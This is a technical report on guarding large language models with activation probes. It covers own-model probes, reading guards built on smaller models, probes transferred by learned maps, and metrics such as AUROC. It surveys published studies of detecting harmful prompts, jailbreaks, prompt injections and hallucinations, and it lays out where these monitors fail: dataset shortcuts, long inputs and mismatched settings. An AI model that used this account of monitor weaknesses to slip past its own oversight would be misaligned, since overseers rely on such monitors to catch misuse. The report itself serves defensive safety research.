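# Guarding a large language model with the activations of a smaller one

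## Probes, forward passes and the ways to guard a model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it. Companies that offer such models to the public often also run a monitor, a system that flags problems such as requests for weapons instructions or answers that the source documents do not support. A monitor can use the text alone, or it can use the numbers that a model computes while processing the text. The usual tool for analyzing those numbers is a probe, a small classifier that detects one property and is often just a single list of weights. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind uses probes against cyber misuse in user-facing versions of its Gemini models.

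A probe usually runs on the activations of the model it guards, the protected model. That model may be very large, or closed to everyone but its owner, which raises the question of whether a smaller model could be used instead. One claim is that a small model can process a large model's text and flag problems in it. Another is that a probe trained on a small model can be useful on a large one. Evidence for either claim is not evidence for the other, because of what a probe is and where its input comes from.

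### What a model computes when it processes text

Before a model can process a sentence, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for an ID number. The model then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each ID, as *Curved Inference* (2025) describes the step. Everything after that is a series of additions to those vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each token the residual stream: every layer of the network takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, layer ℓ does this:

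h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention part moves information between tokens, so the vector at "bank" can hold information about "river" from earlier in the sentence. The feed-forward part works on each token separately. In this report, an activation is the vector at one token after one layer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 8,000 activations, or about 65 million numbers.

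After the last layer, one more linear step turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. A forward pass is a single run of text through all the layers. A model can compute the activations at every token of an existing text in one forward pass, whoever wrote the text. Writing new text takes another pass for each new token.

### From an activation to a score

A linear probe turns one activation h into a score between 0 and 1:

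score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry in h, and w·h is the sum of each weight multiplied by its matching entry. The constant b shifts this sum up or down, and the sigmoid function σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose activations had three numbers instead of thousands. Let h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.5. The products are 1.6, −0.3 and −0.2, which sum to 1.1. Adding b gives 0.6, and σ(0.6) is about 0.65. If the probe is meant to detect harmful requests, this token looks somewhat more harmful than not.

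A developer finds w and b by running labelled examples through the model, recording the activations at a chosen layer, and fitting w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible, without changing the model. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared layers of Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation and chose layer 31 of 80. A linear probe at that layer has 8,193 parameters. A larger classifier could learn more, but Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, keep their probes linear because a multilayer classifier may compute the property by itself, which would make its success weaker evidence of what the activations contain.

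### Many tokens, one verdict

A prompt has many tokens, but the monitor needs one answer. The simplest choice is to score only the last token, which relies on attention to have gathered the relevant information there. Another is to average over all tokens. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues introduced a third method, for long prompts, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. It keeps a moving average of the token scores, in which each new value is half the current score and half the previous average, and takes the highest value the average reaches.

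If six tokens have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.90, 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, the last token gives 0.05, the mean gives 0.34, and the moving average peaks at 0.67, at the fourth token. If 994 harmless tokens follow, each with a score of 0.05, the mean falls to 0.05 but the peak stays at 0.67. The moving average also guards against false alarms from a single odd token. If only the third token had scored high, the moving average would have peaked at 0.48, while the plain maximum would have been 0.90. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) averages over a sliding window of tokens during training for the same reason.

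The best rule depends on where the evidence is in the text. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for bioweapons questions that might take up a small part of a long prompt, and their mean probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tried. McKenzie and colleagues looked for high-stakes conversations, where the stakes are a property of the whole exchange, and the mean was among the best rules. The last token alone consistently did badly. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues got better results from a final token by appending a question to the prompt, roughly whether it contains harmful biological information, and probing the end of that question. This requires some extra computation on the protected model.

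### Thresholds, false alarms and AUROC

To turn scores into decisions, someone sets a threshold and flags every example that scores above it. The false positive rate is the share of harmless examples flagged, and the detection rate (also called recall, or true positive rate) is the share of harmful examples flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector separates harmful from harmless examples without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three harmful examples score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful example scores higher in eleven of the twelve pairs, so AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Some studies of scale use 1 − AUROC as the probe error,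 which is about 0.08 in this example.

AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of harmful and harmless examples, while an operator cares mostly about the few harmless examples with the highest scores. In a test with 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful requests, one detector might give its highest scores to 50 harmless requests, such as chemistry homework, and rank every harmful request above the other 950. Its AUROC is 0.95. But an operator who tolerates a false positive rate of 1% can flag only ten harmless requests, so the threshold must fall among those 50, above every harmful request, and the detector catches no harmful requests. A second detector might rank 90 of the harmful requests above every harmless one and the other ten at random. Its AUROC is also 0.95 (0.90 plus half of 0.10), but it catches at least 90 harmful requests at the same false positive rate.

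Real detectors fall between these extremes. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 on datasets unlike their training data, but the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate. The best language-model monitor in the comparison caught 55%. A 1% false positive rate is also lenient. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the probe would raise about 23 false alarms for each case it catches. The system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built for production flagged 0.05% of real traffic, and they regard an earlier system's 0.38% as a limit on its use. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues consider ordinary AUROC unreliable for such purposes, and instead measure the area on a logarithmic scale between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%.

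A high false positive rate is tolerable when a flag does not lead straight to a refusal. In a two-stage monitor, a detector that takes little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to one that takes more. A probe that is too inaccurate to use on its own can still work well as the first stage. An early version of the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* sent about a tenth of all traffic to its second stage.

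### Four arrangements

A monitor can use activations from a model other than the one it protects, or no activations at all. This gives four ways to guard a model, which differ in what they require of the operator.

| Arrangement | Whose activations | Access to the protected model | What runs for every request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-model probe | The protected model's | Internals, with labelled examples to run through it | The protected model's usual forward pass and the probe |
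| Reading guard | A separate reader's | Text only | One forward pass of the reader and its probe, on top of the protected model |
| Transferred probe | The protected model's | Internals, but no new labels | The protected model's usual forward pass, a conversion of its activations, and the probe |
| Text guard | None | Text only | A separate model that produces a verdict, on top of the protected model |

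An own-model probe adds very little computing because it reads activations that the protected model produces anyway when it processes the request. It can also score each token of the answer as it appears. But only someone who controls the protected model's software can collect the activations, which for a commercial model means its developer.

A reading guard avoids that requirement. In the simplest version, described in *CORTEX* (2026), a closed model writes an answer, an open model splits the question and answer into its own tokens, and the detector uses the open model's internal representations at the answer tokens. Rathmayr and colleagues call the reader an observer. It processes the source documents, the question and the finished answer in one forward pass and generates no text. Their probe averages the activations over the answer tokens only, since the documents and the question are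 the same whether or not the answer is faithful. A reading guard can also use more than a linear probe. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) compute eighteen kinds of feature from the reader, including attention patterns, and feed them to an ensemble of classifiers.

Singh and colleagues name three situations that call for a reader: the protected model is behind a closed interface; a service sends requests to several models and would need a detector for each; or the protected model is so large that a second run for detection would double the bill. The first two are sound reasons, but the third is weaker because an operator who saves the activations from the original run doesn't need a second one. A reading guard is tied to its reader instead of the protected model. Rathmayr and colleagues warn that the input template and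 numerical precision must match those used in training. Accidental precision mismatches during development lowered their AUROC by between 0.02 and 0.16.

A text guard and a reading guard are both separate models that take in the protected model's text, but a text guard's verdict comes from its output and a reading guard's from its activations. For their text guards, Kramár and colleagues put the request into a prompt for a Gemini model and parse its reply, while Cunningham, Peng and colleagues train smaller Claude models to complete a question with "harmful" or "not". Rathmayr and colleagues compared the two kinds of verdict on the same four readers. When they asked each reader whether any part of an answer lacked support, the probability of "Yes" gave an AUROC between 0.418 and 0.728, while probes on the same models' activations gave 0.879 to 0.894. They conclude that the activations carry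 information that the stated verdict lacks. That may well be right, but the probes were trained on 15,090 labelled answers and the questioning used no training, so part of the gap must come from the labels. In tests by McKenzie and colleagues, by contrast, large prompted models had a higher AUROC than the probes.

To make a transferred probe, a developer trains a probe on one model, perhaps a small one, and applies it to another. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) does this with a learned linear map between the residual streams of the two models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each activation by its angular distance from a fixed set of reference examples, or anchors, that both models have processed. With either method, the small model is no longer needed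 once the probe is ready. The large model must still run on every request, and someone must have access to its internals, so a transferred probe doesn't help anyone working with a closed model. The developer avoids collecting labels and fitting a probe on the large model, but serving costs no less than with a probe trained on the large model itself. A reading guard needs no access to the large model's internals, but it does require running the small model on every request.

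### Why a probe does not simply fit another model

A transfer needs maps or anchors because w and b usually can't be copied directly from one model to another. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has activations of 4,096 numbers and the 70-billion-parameter one has 8,192, so a weight list from the smaller model covers only half of the entries in the larger model's activations. The models also differ in depth, with 32 layers and 80, and the middle of one network may not correspond to the middle of the other.

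The coordinates of the residual stream are largely arbitrary, so equal widths do not solve the problem. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that every layer reads from the stream and adds to it through matrices, so rotating the whole stream and adjusting all those matrices to match produces an identical function with completely different coordinates. They tried this on a real model, slightly modified to remove one small dependence on coordinates, and a random rotation changed its prediction error by less than the choice of random seed does.

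In the three-number example, rotating the first two coordinates by 90 degrees changes (2, −1, 0.5) to (−1, −2, 0.5). The model with the rotated stream behaves exactly as before, but the old probe now computes −1.6 − 0.5 = −2.1, and its score drops from 0.65 to 0.11. Rotating w in the same way, to (0.3, −0.8, −0.4), restores the score to 0.65. The information is therefore still there, and the copied probe fails only because its weights point in the wrong direction.

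Elhage, Lasenby and Olah report that training does favour some coordinates in practice, probably as a side effect of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. But a preference within one model is no reason to expect two models to represent the same concept in the same place. When Bakker and Louizos copied ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have equal width and depth, the probes performed at chance.

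Closely related models are an exception, because a model fine-tuned from a base model inherits its coordinates and may stay close to them. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) took probes for harmful requests from base models in four families and applied them to a distilled reasoning model and an instruction-tuned chat model. The probes ranked prompts about as well as before, although further training had turned the relevant direction by up to 35 degrees. A vector turned that far keeps 82% of its length along the old direction, which may be why the probes still work. However, a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of the benign ones that merely sound harmful.

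## Experiments in which a small model reads a larger model's text

A reading guard avoids the problem of mismatched coordinates because its developer trains and runs the probe on the same small model. The open question is whether that model's activations contain enough information to judge a larger model's input or output. That depends on where the evidence is. A harmful prompt usually contains the evidence in its own wording. To judge an answer based on a source document, the small model has to compare the two texts, but it can process both. If an answer gives a false date without a source document, the small model has to rely on whatever it learned about the subject in training.

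### Harmful prompts

Prompts are the easiest case because the guard and the protected model read exactly the same text. A user or an attacker wrote the prompt, so the guard isn't missing the activations of a model that wrote it. The label also depends only on the text, since a request for bomb-making instructions is harmful whichever model receives it. An experiment that probes an 8-billion-parameter model's activations on the prompts it receives therefore also tests that model as a guard for a larger one.

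In some domains, a model with 1 billion parameters is enough to detect harmful prompts. In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on small open models with 500 labelled prompts per domain. They fitted each probe at the layer where a single direction best separated safe from unsafe prompts. The table gives their F1 scores for two sizes of Llama 3.2. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful), and a perfect detector scores 1.

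| Test | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Law | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Data protection (GDPR) | 0.975 | 0.979 |
| Code | 0.958 | 0.965 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.954 | 0.958 |
| EU AI Act | 0.944 | 0.924 |
| Human resources (two subsets) | 0.930–0.933 | 0.947–0.950 |
| Education | 0.909 | 0.928 |
| Social media (three subsets) | 0.775–0.817 | 0.800–0.834 |
| Prompt injection | 0.876 | 0.878 |
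| Implicit hate speech | 0.745 | 0.749 |

Tripling the size of the reader barely changes the English results, and for the EU AI Act the smaller model is ahead. The gap is wider in sixteen other languages, where the 3B model led by between 0.024 (Hindi) and 0.077 (Japanese). Those probes were each trained on only 200 prompts, taken from a different benchmark, so language may not be the only cause. Still, a reader that is good enough for English could be a poor choice for a multilingual service. Vocabulary may partly explain the high scores in finance and law, since BERT-base, a much older and smaller text encoder, reached 0.947 in finance with the same method.

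Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, used a larger reader, Llama-3.1-8B, and replaced the linear probe with a six-layer network on the final layer's activations. Its F1 was 0.991 on the WildJailbreak prompts that don't disguise their purpose, 0.827 on BeaverTails and 0.835 on AEGIS 2.0. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) also includes WildJailbreak's disguised prompts. With these included, a similar classifier on the same model had an AUROC of 0.981 and an F1, averaged over harmful and benign prompts, of 0.938. Disguised prompts are therefore harder to classify, but the activations still retain most of the information needed to tell harmful prompts from benign ones.

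A reader can also work without a trained classifier. *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) compares the activations of each new prompt with those of 50 safe and 50 unsafe labelled examples. At each of nine layers, the 13 most similar examples vote. Closer examples get more weight, as do layers that separate the two classes well. A separate sentence encoder produces a second score, and the system uses whichever score is further from the midpoint, or a blend if they are about equally far. The paper reports F1 scores equal to or better than those of fine-tuned guards in six domains. These include coding, healthcare and jailbreaks, according to a summary also titled *kNNGuard* (2026) from Mindgard, the company involved. To move to a new domain, an operator only replaces the examples.

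The method is less accurate when the stored examples do not resemble the traffic. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) tested it with two readers of about 4 billion parameters. On harmful content, the AUROC of the activation score fell from 0.742 for prompts of up to 256 tokens to 0.554 for prompts of more than 1,000. The stored examples were all short, and the last-token activations of long prompts lie in a different region from those of short ones. When Ronchetti added a bank of longer examples and took scores at every 256th token, the AUROC on long prompts rose to 0.828, which showed that the readers' activations already contained a signal the original scoring method had missed.

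A change of dataset can similarly degrade a trained probe. The security company Zenity describes a simple reading guard in Zenity Labs' *Looking Inside*. The guard passes each prompt to a separate Llama-3.1-8B and applies logistic regression to the activations. The full paper, Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), uses 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts. In ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets, the probe had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out one dataset at a time and trained on the rest, it fell to 0.912. With four readers of 2B to 27B parameters, the drop in AUROC ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

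This is probably because many of the datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so a probe can succeed by recognizing the dataset. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the dataset from activations, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Ermellino and colleagues and Khatri and colleagues trained and tested within the same datasets or domains, so their figures are probably also higher than they would be on real traffic.

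At a threshold that flagged 6.8% of benign business requests, Zenity's classifier caught 69.7% of direct harmful requests, 71.2% of jailbreaks and 66.7% of indirect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in emails, code or tables. The same Llama model, prompted for a verdict in words, caught 85.2%, 60.0% and 7.1% respectively, and flagged 4.4% of benign requests. Zenity Labs write that prompting was worse in all categories, but by their own figures it caught more of the direct requests. They consider the classifier too inaccurate to use alone and recommend it as one stage of a larger system.

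### Answers that come with a source document

When a guard reads text that another model wrote, it lacks that model's activations. This may matter little if the answer and its source contain everything needed to judge the answer.

Singh and colleagues tested this with seven open models as readers, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Gemma-2-9B. Each reader processed a source document, a question and an answer in one forward pass. The main test used data from RAGTruth, a labelled collection of answers, summaries and data descriptions written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. The largest Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters, 140 times as many as the smallest reader.

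Most of the eighteen kinds of feature describe how the reader processes the answer. The largest group concerns attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer. For every head, these features measure how much attention goes to the source document and how widely the attention is spread. The theory is that a faithful answer draws more attention to its source. Other features measure the size of the residual stream and of the feed-forward output at each layer, how the reader's next-token predictions change with depth, and how improbable the answer is under the reader's predictions. Three more track attention to the source across the answer's tokens, including the lowest value at any token.

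Three more features do not depend on the reader's activations: the length of the answer relative to the source, the word overlap between the two, and the score from HHEM-2.1, a separate hallucination detector from Vectara.

The detector is an ensemble of classifiers trained on these features, using 72,135 examples from five datasets, with 15% set aside for validation and 15% for testing. A second ensemble, trained only on RAGTruth, did better on that dataset, and the RAGTruth column below gives its results. ANLI tests whether a passage supports a statement, with examples designed to mislead models, and MedHallu contains medical answers. The last column shows results on LLM-AggreFact, a collection not used in training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of faithful answers that the detector does not flag.

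| Reader | RAGTruth, AUROC | ANLI, AUROC | MedHallu, AUROC | LLM-AggreFact, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.825 | 0.886 | 0.974 | 0.678 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.819 | 0.881 | 0.952 | 0.687 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.814 | 0.894 | 0.965 | 0.678 |
| LLaMA-3-3B | 0.824 | 0.901 | 0.977 | 0.671 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.835 | 0.938 | 0.990 | 0.690 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.819 | 0.917 | 0.983 | 0.686 |
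| Gemma-2-9B | 0.837 | 0.927 | 0.985 | 0.699 |

On RAGTruth, the seven readers score within 2.3 points of each other, although the largest is eighteen times the size of the smallest, and the 3B LLaMA scores higher than the 8B one. Singh and colleagues conclude that detection quality levels off and that architecture matters more than size.

The RAGTruth results do not establish this, because every reader was combined with the same three features: HHEM-2.1, answer length and word overlap. Their values are identical whichever model does the reading, so they may keep a weak reader's score close to a strong one's. The paper does not report results without them. Its feature importances do not show how much the HHEM score contributes. The two attention features account for over 88% of the importance in one classifier, but they also make up between 85% and 96% of its input columns, going by the layer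 and head counts in the paper, so their number alone would produce roughly that share. The HHEM score is a single column, and measuring its contribution would require removing it and retraining the ensemble.

The other columns of the table also count against the claim. Probe error (1 − AUROC), which other studies find follows a power law in model size, falls from 0.114 to 0.062 on ANLI and from 0.026 to 0.010 on MedHallu between Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. So size does help when the text calls for careful inference or medical knowledge. Even on RAGTruth, the larger Qwen and Gemma models beat the smaller ones. The LLaMA reversal is a poor basis for choosing a reader, because the difference is only 0.005 on about 2,260 test answers, has no confidence intervals, and is 0.003 in another of the paper's tables.

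The comparison with the writer's own activations has a similar weakness. The baseline, ReDeEP, uses the writing model's internals and reached an AUROC of 0.733 or 0.746 on RAGTruth, depending on whether it scored tokens or longer chunks. All seven readers scored higher. However, ReDeEP combines only two scores in a regression, while the readers supplied hundreds of features to an ensemble that also used an external detector's output. The result shows that the ensemble outperforms ReDeEP, but testing whether reading from outside is better or worse than reading from inside would require extracting the same features from the writer.

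Singh and colleagues also report an AUROC for each writer, but these figures do not measure how well the method works on individual writers' text. According to the paper's limitations section, the processed data contained no record of which model wrote which answer, and the groups are synthetic ones of 377 answers each. With Gemma-2-9B as the reader, the reported AUROC is 0.849 for GPT-4, 0.837 for GPT-3.5, 0.814 for Mistral-7B, and 0.840, 0.843 and 0.828 for Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B. The similar values are therefore not evidence that a small reader copes equally well with large and small writers. RAGTruth does include answers from all six models, so the overall AUROC still shows that the method works on their text taken together.

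On LLM-AggreFact, every reader scored between 5.1 and 7.9 points below MiniCheck-FT5, a text classifier with a balanced accuracy of 0.750. The paper attributes the gap to document length, since the training sources were cut to 1,200 characters and the LLM-AggreFact documents average around 3,000. Between six and nine of the features reversed direction, so values that had indicated a hallucination now indicated a faithful answer. The paper predicts that longer training documents and two additional datasets will reduce the gap to between one and three points, but it has not shown this. For now, an operator with unfamiliar documents would do better with the text classifier.

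Ronchetti found a steeper drop with the kNNGuard method on a different collection of answers and sources, from an AUROC of 0.994 on short inputs to 0.556 on long ones. Part of that drop probably comes from differences between datasets rather than length, because the short reference examples all came from HaluEval and the longer test passages come largely from elsewhere. Even the 0.5B reader of Singh and colleagues scores 0.999 on HaluEval. With longer reference examples from other datasets, the AUROC reached 0.853 on medium-length inputs, but only 0.607 on those above 1,000 tokens.

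A simpler experiment shows the effect of reader size more clearly. *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) fitted one linear probe to the reader's activation at the final full stop, with no outside features. For the news data, GPT-4.1-mini replaced a sentence in a summary with either an accurate sentence or one containing an invented detail. For a second dataset, ContraTales, o4-mini wrote story endings that either fit the earlier text or contradicted it, for example by having a bald character go for a haircut.

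On news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, Gemma-2-9B reached an F1 of 0.98, and even GPT-2-small, a model from 2019, scored 0.78. The contradictions were much harder, with Gemma-2-9B scoring between 0.70 and 0.75 in different analyses and Gemma-2-27B scoring 0.84. A larger reader clearly helps here, which again suggests that the flat results on RAGTruth are specific to that test.

Fine-tuning may improve a reader with less compute than switching to a larger model. When O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on 1,000 correct story endings and refitted the probe, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.89, above the unmodified 27B model. But ContraTales has only 2,000 examples, and if some of those 1,000 endings were also in the test data, part of the gain came from the model having already seen them.

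O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the near-perfect scores on news may be too high, because sentences written on instruction may contain patterns that real errors lack. The probe may also partly measure whether a sentence repeats earlier material. When they ran it on a million passages of ordinary text, it gave its lowest scores, meaning the least like a hallucination, to passages full of repetition. Checking for repetition works for many summaries, but a faithful summary can also use new words. *Do transformers notice their own mistakes?*, a shorter account by the same group (Jayasekara, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025), lists gaps in world knowledge and reasoning over several steps as unsolved.

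### Errors that no document reveals

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, supplied the labels. In a check with deliberately inserted errors, this labeling procedure found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

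The experiment used one detector for each of five models between 7B and 70B and applied every detector to text by all five. This is close to a fair comparison of reader and writer, because the method is the same for both. When a detector processed another model's text, its AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model result. Since the best same-model detectors score about 0.90, a loss of that size means 20% to 40% more probe error. Besides a linear probe, each detector included LoRA adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to the layers below the probe, so the reader is a modified model that the operator must run separately.

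In these results, a small guard reading a large model's text has two disadvantages. Detectors on larger models did better on text from every model, although they also had more adapter weights, which may explain part of the advantage. Every detector also did worse on text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model states correct facts that a small one never learned and cannot tell from inventions. Even on text from the model they were built on, the best detectors caught only about 70% of the invented entities in long answers at a false positive rate of 10%.

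### What the writer's own activations add

A second model can also have an advantage over the writer in detecting errors, because two models rarely make the same mistakes. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled fifteen additional answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all of them had the same wrong meaning. Self-consistent errors do not become rarer as models grow, unlike errors that vary between samples. They are also harder to detect from the model's own activations. On a set of science questions, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations had an AUROC of 0.925 for varying errors, but only 0.792 for self-consistent ones.

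Tan and colleagues then passed the answers to a second model, the verifier, trained a probe on its activations, and combined the two scores:

score = (1 − λ) · writer's probe + λ · verifier's probe

The weight λ was chosen on validation data. Across four writers and two sets of questions, the combination raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors by 0.015 to 0.082 when training and test questions came from the same set, and by 0.050 to 0.100 when they came from different sets. One reason is that the models seldom make such errors on the same questions. Llama-3.1-70B repeated an error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B did. But the verifier in these tests was always larger than the writer, so its greater knowledge may explain much of the gain.

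For one writer, Qwen2.5-7B, the paper also reports results for smaller verifiers, with each probe listed separately. All the figures are AUROCs for self-consistent errors on the science questions.

| Verifier | Writer's probe alone | Verifier's probe alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.825 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.825 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.825 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
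| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.825 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

A probe on a reader less than half the writer's size comes within about 0.01 of the writer's own probe, which proves that outside activations carry a usable signal. The writer's activations may still contain information that the reader's lack. To test this, one has to combine the two probes and see whether detection improves. With Llama-3.2-3B as the reader, it improves by about 0.03, so the writer's activations probably did contain something extra, although combining any two imperfect detectors tends to help a little. The gain is only 0.005 with a 70B reader and zero with the 72B reader.

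The test also favours the reader, because it covers only the errors that the writer's own probe detects least well. When a model's wrong answers vary, its activations may contain traces of uncertainty that the finished text does not. Qwen2.5-7B's own probe had an AUROC of 0.889 on these varying errors, and Tan and colleagues give no figure for a reader alone. An operator who relies only on a small reader could therefore lose more detection performance on them than the table suggests.

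## Learned maps that carry a probe between models of different size

A reading guard does not use the protected model's activations, which may contain information that the finished text lacks. A developer who wants that information without training a new probe can adapt a small model's probe to the large model. The two models represent the same text in different coordinates, so the probe must be converted, and the most direct way to do this is to learn a map from examples.

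### How a map moves a probe

The simplest conversion is an affine map, which multiplies an activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

h_large ≈ A·h_small + b

To fit the map, a developer runs the same text through both models and records the activations at one layer of each. If the models share a tokenizer, every token yields a pair of vectors, h_small and h_large. The developer then finds the A and b that minimize the squared difference between A·h_small + b and h_large across all pairs. The text doesn't need labels, but for the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3, A has about 33.6 million entries, so the fit takes a lot of text.

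This map turns small-model activations into large-model ones, and a probe needs the opposite. Its weights w fit a small-model activation, while the operator has a large-model activation to score. The developer therefore fits a second map, downward:

h_small ≈ D·h_large + d

Substituting this into the probe's weighted sum (with the probe's constant written as c, since b now belongs to the map) gives:

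w·h_small + c ≈ (Dᵀw)·h_large + (w·d + c)

Dᵀ is D with its rows and columns swapped. The result is another linear probe, with one weight for each number in the large model's activation. The developer computes these weights once.

The upward map is the right one for a steering vector, which a developer adds to a model's activations during generation to change the output, for example to make it more cheerful. Adding v to h_small changes A·h_small + b by A·v, so A·v is the matching vector for the large model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) calls this rule the steering law and the rule for probes the probe law. The two laws give the same vector only in special cases, such as when the map is a pure rotation.

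Suppose the small model's activations are two numbers, (x, y), and the large model's are three, (2y + 1, x, z), where z is something the small model does not represent. The downward map, from the large model to the small one, takes the second number as x and half the first number minus 0.5 as y. A probe on the small model with w = (1, 1) and c = −1.5 then becomes a probe on the large model with weights (0.5, 1, 0) and a constant of −2. If the developer uses the upward map by mistake, the weights are (2, 1, 0), and the last column of the table shows the results.

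| Text | Small activation | Original probe | Large activation | Correct transfer | Wrong map, before any constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (3, −1) | 0.5 | (−1, 3, 5) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Harmless | (0, 1) | −0.5 | (3, 0, −2) | −0.5 | 6 |

The correct transfer reproduces the original sums exactly, while the wrong one scores the harmless text above the harmful one, and adding a constant to the scores cannot change that order.

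The example also shows a limit of the method. The transferred probe has a weight of zero on z, so it would miss any information about harm in z that a probe trained on the large model could use.

Comparing the raw weights of probes does not reveal whether a map exists between their models. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports that probes from four model families had nearly perpendicular weight vectors, with cosines below 0.02, although each probe detected harmful responses well. It concludes that each model has a different detection direction, but the weights would look just as unrelated if all four models held the same information in different coordinates.

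### Model stitching

In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) measured how much an affine map, which they call a stitch, preserves. They fitted the upward and downward maps together on 180,000 samples of web text, with a penalty if mapping up and back down did not recover the original activations. For a given layer of the small model, they chose the layer of the large one whose activations correlated with it most strongly.

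In their basic test, one model processes the text up to the chosen layer, the map converts the activations, and a second model runs its remaining layers on the result. The table shows how much the next-token prediction loss rises compared with the second model on its own.

| Pair, with layers | Small model starts | Large model starts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M (3) and 160M (4) | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-2 small (6) and medium (10) | 11% | 9.1% |
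| Gemma 2 2B (20) and 9B (33) | 39% | 8.3% |

The downward map, which is the one used for probes, loses less than the upward map in every pair. Part of the gap comes from the small model's own limits. When GPT-2 small starts the computation and GPT-2 medium finishes it, the loss is 3.08, almost the same as for GPT-2 small alone (3.07).

The main test of probes used the two Pythia models and eight classification datasets. A probe trained on the 70M model and applied to the 160M model's mapped activations was about as accurate as a probe trained on the 160M model. This is direct evidence that a probe trained on one model can work on a model of a different size, but the larger model is tiny by current standards and the tasks were general ones, such as recognizing a language.

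Chen and colleagues also transferred sparse autoencoders from small models to large ones. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from many thousands. Researchers use it to find the concepts a model represents. Each feature has a set of weights that detects it and a vector that writes it back into the activation. Chen and colleagues transferred the weights in the same way as a probe and the vector in the same way as a steering vector. Without further training, the transferred autoencoders left 39% to 52% of the variance in the large models' activations unexplained, compared with 11% to 21% on the small models. Probes built on their features were better than chance on most datasets, but did poorly on the code and language datasets until Chen and colleagues retrained them.

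The transferred autoencoders were more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, training from one reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less compute than training from scratch. This saves compute only if the small model's autoencoder already exists. By the paper's estimates, a full training run takes 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations on the 70M model and 1.2 × 10¹⁷ on the 160M model, so a developer who trained the small autoencoder only for this purpose would use more compute than they saved.

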